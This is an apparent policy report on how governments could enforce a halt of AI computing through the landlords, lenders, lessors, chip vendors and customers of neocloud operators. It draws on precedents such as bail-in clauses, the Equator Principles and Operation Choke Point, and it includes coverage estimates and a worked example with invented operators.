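In a bail-in, regulators reduce a failing bank's debts or convert them into shares, so that its creditors bear the losses before taxpayers do. Courts in New York or London might refuse to apply a European bail-in to a contract under their own law. Article 55 of the EU's 2014 bank recovery directive therefore requires EU banks to include a clause in many of their contracts under non-EU law. In this clause, the other party accepts that a bail-in could reduce what the bank owes it.

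Nobody publishes a count of these terms, but New York loan agreements with European lenders now routinely include them. A bank that leaves one out may be breaking the law. The requirement took full effect in 2016 and applied to new obligations, so older contracts could continue without the term. Some companies also refused to accept it, or used standard contracts that a single bank couldn't change. In 2019 the EU added an exception that let banks notify their regulator when including the term was impracticable. A halt rule would need a similar exception, perhaps for electricity contracts with public utilities, but a broad one could make the clause easy to avoid.

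#### Sanctions clauses in loans

Sanctions clauses like the one in CoreWeave's May loan are now standard in large international loans, though no reliable count exists. They became common without a protocol or law dictating their wording. Banks want them because governments punish banks themselves for sanctions violations. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to violating US sanctions and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion.

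Banks have started to include AI chip export controls in loan terms. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Citigroup and JPMorgan added such terms to a potential loan for Bridge Data Centres, a Singapore company owned by the investment firm Bain Capital. The loan could grow to $6.6 billion. The terms would make Bridge responsible for following US chip export controls, and a breach could let the banks declare a default. Bridge once sold computing capacity to Megaspeed, a company that US officials are investigating over alleged chip smuggling, which Megaspeed denies.

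This is the best evidence that lenders will accept responsibility for how a data center uses its chips when they fear the consequences of ignoring it. But about a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said their firms had not changed their terms, because American banks faced the greater risk. A halt clause would probably spread just as unevenly, appearing only where governments could punish lenders for leaving it out.

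#### The Equator Principles

In 2003, banks adopted the Equator Principles, a voluntary set of environmental and social standards for large projects. Campaign groups had complained that private lenders were financing projects in developing countries without the standards that public institutions imposed (Conventus Law, 2020). Banks that sign the principles agree not to finance projects that don't comply (Equator Principles, 2020). The principles cover project finance for projects costing at least $10 million and some corporate loans of at least $50 million. They don't apply retroactively, but they do cover expansions of existing projects.

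The banks enforce the standards through promises that borrowers make in loan documents, so the Equator Principles already provide a way to put standards into loan contracts. Milbank's *The New Equator Principles* (2020) advises both sides to check carefully that the borrower can keep those promises. The Principles could cover even a 2 MW neocloud site, with $24 million of chips, if a bank financed it as a project, but an ordinary $17 million equipment loan to the same operator would probably be exempt.

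BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) counts 126 signatories in June 2026, down from 138, mainly because many banks, particularly American ones, left in 2024. The American banks that left included Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo. The organization behind the Principles doesn't verify how signatories apply them, according to Equator Principles' *Signatories &amp; EPFI Reporting*. Two years after leaving this voluntary standard, Citigroup and JPMorgan added chip rules that the US government could punish them for ignoring.

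Perez describes the same weakness in the response to Conficker, a computer worm that spread in 2008. Security companies and internet registries worked together to contain it, but a participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do."

The Equator Principles now have guidance for data centers, which recognizes neoclouds as a separate category (Equator Principles, 2026). The guidance covers matters such as energy, water and noise, but leaves the intended use of a data center to each bank's own policies. It also shows banks' influence falling steadily from the design stage until the site is running, when they mostly monitor it. A bank that wanted a halt clause would have to ask for one before it committed its money.

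### How fast the clause would spread

If companies added the clause only to new contracts, it would spread as old ones expired. If start dates were evenly spread and the number of contracts didn't grow, companies would replace about 22% of 4.5-year loans (1/4.5) and 10% of 10-year leases each year. The last two columns assume that the number of leases grows by half or doubles every year.

| Years after the start | Loans, no growth | Leases, no growth | Leases, 50% growth | Leases, doubling |
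|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 10% | 40% | 55% |
| 2 | 44% | 20% | 64% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 30% | 79% | 91% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 93% | 98% |

Growth adds new data halls whose leases have the clause, but it doesn't change the original leases. In all three lease columns, 70% of those still lack the clause after three years. In a fast-growing industry, most leases are also recent, so fewer expire each year than the table assumes. Large leases can also last much longer than 10 years. DLA Piper (2025) gives 15 to 20 years as common for hyperscalers, so only 5% to 7% would expire each year. A tenant with an option to extend, as CoreWeave has at Ellendale, could usually keep its old terms for even longer.

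Coverage of whole clusters would be lower still, because each cluster needs the clause in all four contracts. After two years without growth, the clause would be in 20% of property leases, 44% of loans, and 40% of five-year hardware leases and five-year customer contracts. If the contracts' start dates were unrelated, only 1.4% of clusters would have the clause in all four. If companies signed the four contracts together wherever possible, coverage could approach 20%, the figure for property leases.

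Refinancing would lead to loans being replaced sooner. If borrowers refinanced after three years on average, a third of loans would be replaced each year. EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the rating agency Moody's has highlighted data-center loans that come due between 2027 and 2029, so lenders will soon have many chances to ask for new terms. But refinancing a loan doesn't reopen the lease.

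A mass amendment like ISDA's could cover existing contracts within months. Loans with many lenders would be the hardest to amend. A majority can usually add a duty to obey a halt, but postponing a payment normally requires the consent of every lender it affects. One fund with a small share of the loan could therefore refuse a postponement that the neocloud needs to stay solvent while it obeys the halt. It would be much easier to include the postponement when the loan is signed.

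### Who would want it, and what it would cost

AI developers that support a coordinated pause have the most to gain from a halt clause. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for an international ability to slow AI development, according to Perez, and several chief executives endorsed a proposal for coordinated checkpoints in September. Without a halt clause, a developer that paused might still owe its neoclouds the full price of idle machines. At Anthropic's rate with SpaceX, that would be $1.25 billion a month. A neocloud that expected a government to order a halt would also want the clause's protection from default, though it would prefer to avoid the duty to stop.

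Large tenants with no interest in a pause would probably refuse a clause that permits a halt. 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Data Center Penalty Clauses Surged to $5M a Day* (2026) relays a report that tenants are demanding more than $5 million a day from developers that deliver data centers late. A tenant that values time so highly is unlikely to let its landlord switch off the power. Hardware lessors would object too, since their investors expect rent whatever happens. Retail colocation providers could impose the clause on small customers through their standard terms, so it might appear first in the contracts that cover the least computing.

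Landlords' lenders would worry most about customers leaving after a long halt, since a customer will want the right to leave if the machines stay off for, say, 90 days. DLA Piper notes that in several cases in 2025, tenants ended or withdrew from large leases, leaving developers with empty buildings and lenders with greater exposure.

A halt clause with a firm time limit shouldn't add much to the cost of borrowing. A lender that received no interest for 30 days on an 11% loan would lose about 0.9% of the balance. If it expected a 5% chance of one such halt each year, it would need to raise its rate by only about 0.05 percentage points. The increase would be smaller if interest kept accruing, as in the table of terms. If the halt could last a year, the increase would be 0.55 points, before counting the chips' lost value or the risk that the customer never returned.

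Lenders would probably charge more than these figures at first, because nobody has experience with AI halts to base a price on. They would also have to pay lawyers, and perhaps technical consultants, to check the clause. projectfinance.law's *Revised Equator Principles may make projects more costly to finance* raised a similar concern about the 2020 rules. But data-center lawyers already deal with uncertain events. WilmerHale's *Data Center Outsourcing* (2026) recommends that contracts provide for unfinished buildings, pending permits and possible power delays. Adding a 30-day halt to that list would be fairly cheap for a new cluster, provided its landlord, lessor, lenders and customer all accepted the same wording.

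## Whether many operators could be reached at once

An authority saves effort by working through upstream parties only if they are far fewer than the neoclouds. CRE Daily's *Neocloud Tenants Spark Data Center Financing Concerns* reports that the property firm JLL counts more than 190 neocloud operators, which supports the usual estimate of about 200. The number of upstream parties an authority needs depends on whether it wants to stop most of the computing or most of the operators.

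Six firms earn the vast majority of neocloud revenue. If that means 90% of about $12 billion a quarter, the other 184 or so operators share $1.2 billion, an average of roughly $6.5 million each. Measured AI gives a price of about $2.65 an hour for an H100 on a one-year contract in May 2026. At that price, around 1,100 rented chips would earn $6.5 million in a quarter. Orders to those six firms would then reach 90% of the revenue but only about 3% of the operators.

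### Concentration at each layer

No single company dominates conventional colocation. ABI Research's *Top 25 Largest Data Center Companies in the U.S* (2026) puts active American data-center capacity at 17.2 GW in 2025. Equinix, the largest colocation firm, had 995 MW, or just under 6%. The five largest colocation firms (Equinix, QTS, Digital Realty, CyrusOne and DataBank) had 22%, and the 14 in the top 25 had 36%. There are also many smaller colocation firms. Synergy Research Group's *Colocation Market Tracker* covers over 270 providers worldwide.

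These figures include all kinds of computing, so they are only a rough guide to who houses AI chips. They also seem to undercount neoclouds. ABI Research lists CoreWeave at 212 MW, but CoreWeave reported more than 1 GW of active power a few months later. ABI may have credited much of CoreWeave's leased space to its landlords.

Former bitcoin miners are a more concentrated group of landlords. According to *Three Bitcoin Miners Control Two-Thirds of Sector's AI Deals* (2026), the research firm Bernstein found that in July Applied Digital, TeraWulf and Hut 8 held $89.7 billion of the group's $133 billion in AI data-center contracts, and about 3.2 GW of its roughly 5 GW of contracted capacity. But the group had delivered only about 600 MW, so most of these halls would still have been unbuilt if a halt had come in mid-2026. The capacity the miners could halt should grow about eightfold if they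 finish on schedule by 2028. Some of it will serve tenants that aren't neoclouds, such as Amazon, which rents from Cipher. CoinLab's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2B AI data center lease* (2026) reports that Hut 8 signed an 18-year lease directly with an AI developer in December.

Lending is more dispersed. Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* traces the modern GPU-backed loan to August 2023, when Magnetar and Blackstone led a $2.3 billion loan to CoreWeave. Three years later, Hsu's *Compute in private credit* maps 54 firms that finance computing, from bank syndicates to insurers and sovereign funds. A few lenders appear in several deals. MUFG, for example, helped arrange three of CoreWeave's 2026 loans and led Nebius's first GPU-backed loan. Private-credit firms, which lend investors' money instead of deposits, have provided most GPU finance so far.

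Chip vendors are the most concentrated layer, since NVIDIA supplies nearly every neocloud, but they have the least power over installed machines.

The biggest customers may be easier to reach than landlords, hardware lessors or lenders. Microsoft provided about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to Measured AI, and has also signed large deals with Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and Crusoe. Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could probably stop most of the work on large neoclouds' chips by ending their own jobs, without cutting off other users of the same data center, such as a hospital. Landlords, lessors and lenders would be most useful where these customers refused, or for small operators that these customers don't use.

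### A worked example with ten operators

The ten operators in this table are invented. Together they have 1,000 MW, so each 10 MW is 1% of the total. Prairie, Mesa and Fjord are wholesale landlords, and Metro is a retail colocation firm.

| Operator | MW | Landlord | Lessor | Lender | Vendor | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | Prairie | None | Bank syndicate | NVIDIA | US |
| B | 200 | Prairie | None | Bank syndicate | NVIDIA | US |
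| C | 120 | Mesa | Large lessor | None | NVIDIA | US |
| D | 100 | Owns its site | None | Credit fund | NVIDIA | US |
| E | 100 | Fjord | None | Bank syndicate | NVIDIA | Norway |
| F | 50 | Owns its site | None | None; state-funded | NVIDIA | Gulf state |
| G | 20 | Metro | None | Credit fund | NVIDIA | US |
| H | 5 | Metro | Small lessor | None | NVIDIA | US |
| I | 3 | Owns its site | None | None | NVIDIA | US |
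| J | 2 | Metro | None | None | AMD | US |

The next table shows how much of the capacity depends on each party.

| Party | Share of capacity | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 99.8% | 9 |
| Bank syndicate | 70% | 3 |
| Prairie | 60% | 2 |
| Mesa | 12% | 1 |
| Large lessor | 12% | 1 |
| Credit fund | 12% | 2 |
| Fjord | 10% | 1 |
| Metro | 2.7% | 3 |
| Small lessor | 0.5% | 1 |
| AMD | 0.2% | 1 |
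| All landlords | 84.7% | 7 |
| All lenders | 82% | 5 |
| All lessors | 12.5% | 2 |
| Landlords, lenders and lessors together | 94.7% | 8 |

Prairie houses 22 times as much capacity as Metro, but Metro has more tenants. An authority that contacted landlords in order of megawatts would start with Prairie and might never get to Metro.

Depending on a party doesn't mean that the party can stop the machines, or stop them quickly. To estimate how much would actually go dark, the example assumes the following:

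- Every operator refuses to stop, and switching off a whole site counts as success.
- Landlords control their tenants' breakers. Metro may suspend illegal use without notice.
- Wholesale leases and loans allow 30 days to cure a breach, and a court then needs another 30 days to enforce them.
- A's largest customer has a step-in right that delays eviction by four more months.
- The bank syndicate can't muster a majority to enforce, but the credit fund and the landlords do act.
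- Nobody files for bankruptcy.
- American orders have no force in Norway or the Gulf.
- NVIDIA and AMD can't disable installed chips.

| Legal position | Within a day | Within a week | Within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order binds the operators, and upstream parties use their existing contracts | 2.7% | 2.7% | 44.7% |
| A new law also orders American upstream parties to act | 74.7% | 84.7% | 84.7% |

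In the first case, Metro cuts off G, H and J on day one. Two months later, Prairie evicts B, Mesa evicts C and the credit fund disables D's chips. If B, C and D filed for bankruptcy before then, the three-month figure would fall to 2.7%. A voluntary appeal would achieve at most Metro's 2.7%, and only if Metro chose to read its policy broadly.

In the second case, the American landlords cut the power at their breakers within a day. The credit fund needs a few more days and a court's help to get into D's site, and at that point a marshal could just as well enforce an order against D directly. If Norway joined the halt, the total would rise to 94.7%.

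The second row also depends heavily on one company, Prairie. If a judge suspended the order to Prairie, the share stopped on the first day would fall from 74.7% to 14.7%. In a concentrated layer, the authority has fewer companies to instruct, so opponents also have fewer orders to challenge.

### Operators out of reach

Operators F and I escape in both cases. Operator I has only 0.3% of the capacity, but there could be many cash buyers like it. Another hundred in the example would add 300 MW and lower the share of capacity stopped within a week under the new law from 84.7% to about 65%.

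More operators may come to own everything they use. Telecom Ramblings describes how colocation firms that buy their own chips can borrow more cheaply than new neoclouds, because they have years of audited rental income and buildings to pledge as collateral. Lenders also lose their power over operators that repay their loans. Chip loans usually last three or four years, but Burch and Margulies found four-year-old H100s still renting for around $2.00 an hour in June 2026. A cluster can therefore keep earning money after its loan is repaid.

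Foreign sites are a larger gap. Of the roughly 190,000 chips that Nscale plans to install for Microsoft, about 46% will be in Norway, Britain and Portugal, by Measured AI's figures. American financiers have some influence there. Pimco, Blue Owl and LuminArx led a $1.4 billion loan for Nscale's European hardware, according to City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit*. But they would need European courts to help them seize or disable anything, and the aircraft stranded in Russia showed that an owner's title is of little use if the local state objects. American financiers would lack even this influence over a data center in Indonesia that may receive a loan of $3 billion to $4 billion. 9fin, a debt-market news service, reports that mainly Asia Pacific banks would fund it and that some of its users would be Chinese. Washington's best lever there would be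 its control over chip exports.

State-backed operators are even harder to reach, because the government that funds the operator may also supply its electricity and run the courts a lessor would have to use. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, an AI company building large data centers. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips each to Humain and Abu Dhabi's G42, subject to security and reporting conditions. The department could refuse the next shipment if either company defied a halt, but that would not stop the chips already delivered.

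### Operation Choke Point

American officials have tried before to reach many companies at once through their financiers. In early 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an effort to stop consumer fraud by pursuing the banks and payment processors that gave fraudulent merchants access to customers' accounts. Prosecutors didn't have to find each merchant if they could get its bank to drop it. The department sent more than 50 subpoenas.

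The operation had real fraud to pursue. Four Oaks Bank, in North Carolina, agreed to pay $1.2 million in January 2014 to settle claims that it had let a processor draw money from consumers' accounts despite clear signs of fraud. Two California banks settled similar cases in 2015.

The complaints came from lawful businesses. Online payday lending, a major focus of the operation, was legal in some states and illegal in others. Separately, in 2011 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had published a list of about 30 kinds of merchant that it associated with high-risk activity. The list included Ponzi schemes alongside sellers of firearms, tobacco and coins. Critics argued that banks read it as a list of customers to avoid. Payday lenders said banks had closed their accounts without alleging any wrongdoing, and their trade association sued the regulators in June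 2014. A Republican-led House committee accused the Justice Department of trying to choke off legal industries.

Internal reviews in 2015 were more favorable to the officials. The Justice Department's ethics office found no professional misconduct, and the FDIC's inspector general concluded that the agency had played an inconsequential part in the operation. But the FDIC had already withdrawn its list in July 2014. In January 2015 it told banks to judge customers individually and required its staff to put in writing any recommendation to close an account. The Justice Department announced in August 2017 that the operation was over and would not be repeated. The FDIC settled the payday lenders' lawsuit in 2019 without paying damages.

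The best evidence on its effects comes from the economist Kunal Sachdeva and three co-authors, who compared lending by targeted banks with lending by others. Targeted banks lent less to companies in the disfavored industries and ended some relationships. Most of those companies then borrowed from other banks on similar terms, and their total debt, investment and performance didn't change. Neoclouds could probably switch lenders in the same way, since many kinds of firm now finance chips. They couldn't replace a landlord so easily, because only 1.4% of North American data-center capacity was vacant at the end of 2025, according to Telecom Ramblings.

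### Fair-banking rules since 2025

On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against what its supporters call "debanking" (the text appears in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the order directed regulators to remove "reputational risk" from their guidance and examination manuals. It also enlisted the Small Business Administration, which guarantees loans to small companies. ICBA, a trade association for community banks, says the agency ordered its lenders to stop debanking and report back.

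The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the FDIC then wrote the policy into binding rules, which took effect on June 9, 2026. The rules bar both agencies from requiring or encouraging a bank to drop a customer because of reputation risk, or solely because of "politically disfavored but lawful business activities" thought to carry such a risk (FDIC, 2026). The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026).

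The OCC has also examined what banks did on their own initiative. It published preliminary findings, OCC (2025), in December 2025 and the full report in October 2026. *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) describes limits on coal, oil and gas, firearms, tobacco and digital assets, among other industries. The nine banks include JPMorgan and Citibank, which both lend to data centers. Comptroller Jonathan Gould doubted that the banks' own reforms would be enough and promised to consider further rules. Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) cites outside experts who saw political motives in the report.

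While the AI work is legal, these rules would stop an OCC examiner from urging a bank to drop a neocloud on the grounds that the public had turned against AI. The examiner could still object to a GPU-backed loan as a bad credit risk, because the rule's definition of reputation risk excludes matters clearly and directly related to a bank's finances or operations. Once a binding halt made the work illegal, the protection for lawful business would no longer apply. Regulators may also tell banks to drop anyone on the Treasury's sanctions list.

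A bank that cut off lawful AI firms on its own initiative wouldn't break the 2026 rule, because the rule places no obligations on banks, as the FDIC stated when announcing it. But the bank might appear in the OCC's next report, and it would also have to consider a future administration with different views. Mondaq describes banks as caught between following today's requirements and being punished for it later by the same regulators. A cautious bank would probably wait for a written legal order before supporting a halt. Private-credit funds and landlords are outside these rules, but they have their own commercial reasons to wait.

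### The costs of a broad cut-off

#### Lawful and essential users

Hospital groups and universities are among the better customers of small neoclouds, according to Burch and Margulies, but each typically needs only a few servers drawing less than 0.1 MW. An authority could easily overlook customers that small.

Their small size also makes them easier to protect. A hundred hospital groups at 0.1 MW each would need 10 MW, less than 1% of the power CoreWeave had in use in mid-2026. An authority could reserve that much capacity at sites the halt didn't cover. The hospitals would have to copy their software and patient data there and test the arrangement in advance, which is slow work under medical privacy rules. A halt without this preparation would do real harm, and the benefit of stopping a few more small operators might not justify it.

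#### Credit losses that spread

A halt could push many borrowers into default at once. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a study of hyperscalers' borrowing, describes how separate companies borrow from private-credit funds and insurers while banks support them with credit lines. Problems at one lender can spread to others when loans need refinancing or guarantees fall due. The TPU lease to Anthropic has such a guarantee. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* explains that if Anthropic's payments stop, the chips are sold and Broadcom covers any shortfall on the debt. The more lenders sold chips during the same halt, the more Broadcom would owe.

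A legal standstill on defaults would address most of this danger, because nobody would have to sell. At an assumed interest rate of 6%, a month's interest on that $35 billion debt is $175 million, which investors of this size could wait to receive. A standstill would help much less if the halt had no end date. Chips lose value every month, and neoclouds often hold 15-year leases while their customers sign for a few years or less, so a year-long standstill would mostly postpone the losses.

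#### Mistaken triggers

The risk of forged orders that Perez raised grows with the number of parties. If each of 50 landlords independently had a 1% chance per year of acting on a forged or mistaken order, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 39%. Requiring two independent checks, each wrong 1% of the time, would cut that to about 0.5%. Real checks are rarely that independent, since someone who stole the authority's signing key could deceive both.

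Most such mistakes would be local, because one retail landlord's error would stop only that landlord's tenants, and staff could restore the power once someone called the authority. A single switch for the whole sector would fail less often, but each failure would do much more damage. Leaving the breakers with many landlords would therefore be safer, even though the halt would be slower, at least for precautionary pauses where a few hours make little difference.

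#### Political and commercial coercion

An official who can stop a neocloud through its landlord may never need to issue an order that a court could review, because privately threatening a nervous landlord might be enough. Critics of both Operation Choke Point and the fair-banking campaign, which came from administrations of different parties, accused officials of using banks for political ends.

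Companies could also misuse the power to enforce a halt. A landlord that also rents out chips could report a competing tenant's cluster as prohibited, switch it off for a month and offer the tenant's customers its own machines.

Defenders of upstream control can reply that officials and landlords already have informal leverage, and that a formal procedure would make it easier to see and challenge. The FDIC's 2015 reform applied this principle by requiring examiners to put their recommendations in writing. A halt law could go further by voiding unpublished requests and barring landlords from signing up a tenant's customers during a halt. These rules would deter much of the commercial abuse, since a poached customer is easy to trace. They would do less to restrain a government willing to ignore them, which could still use the equipment and contact lists built for emergencies.
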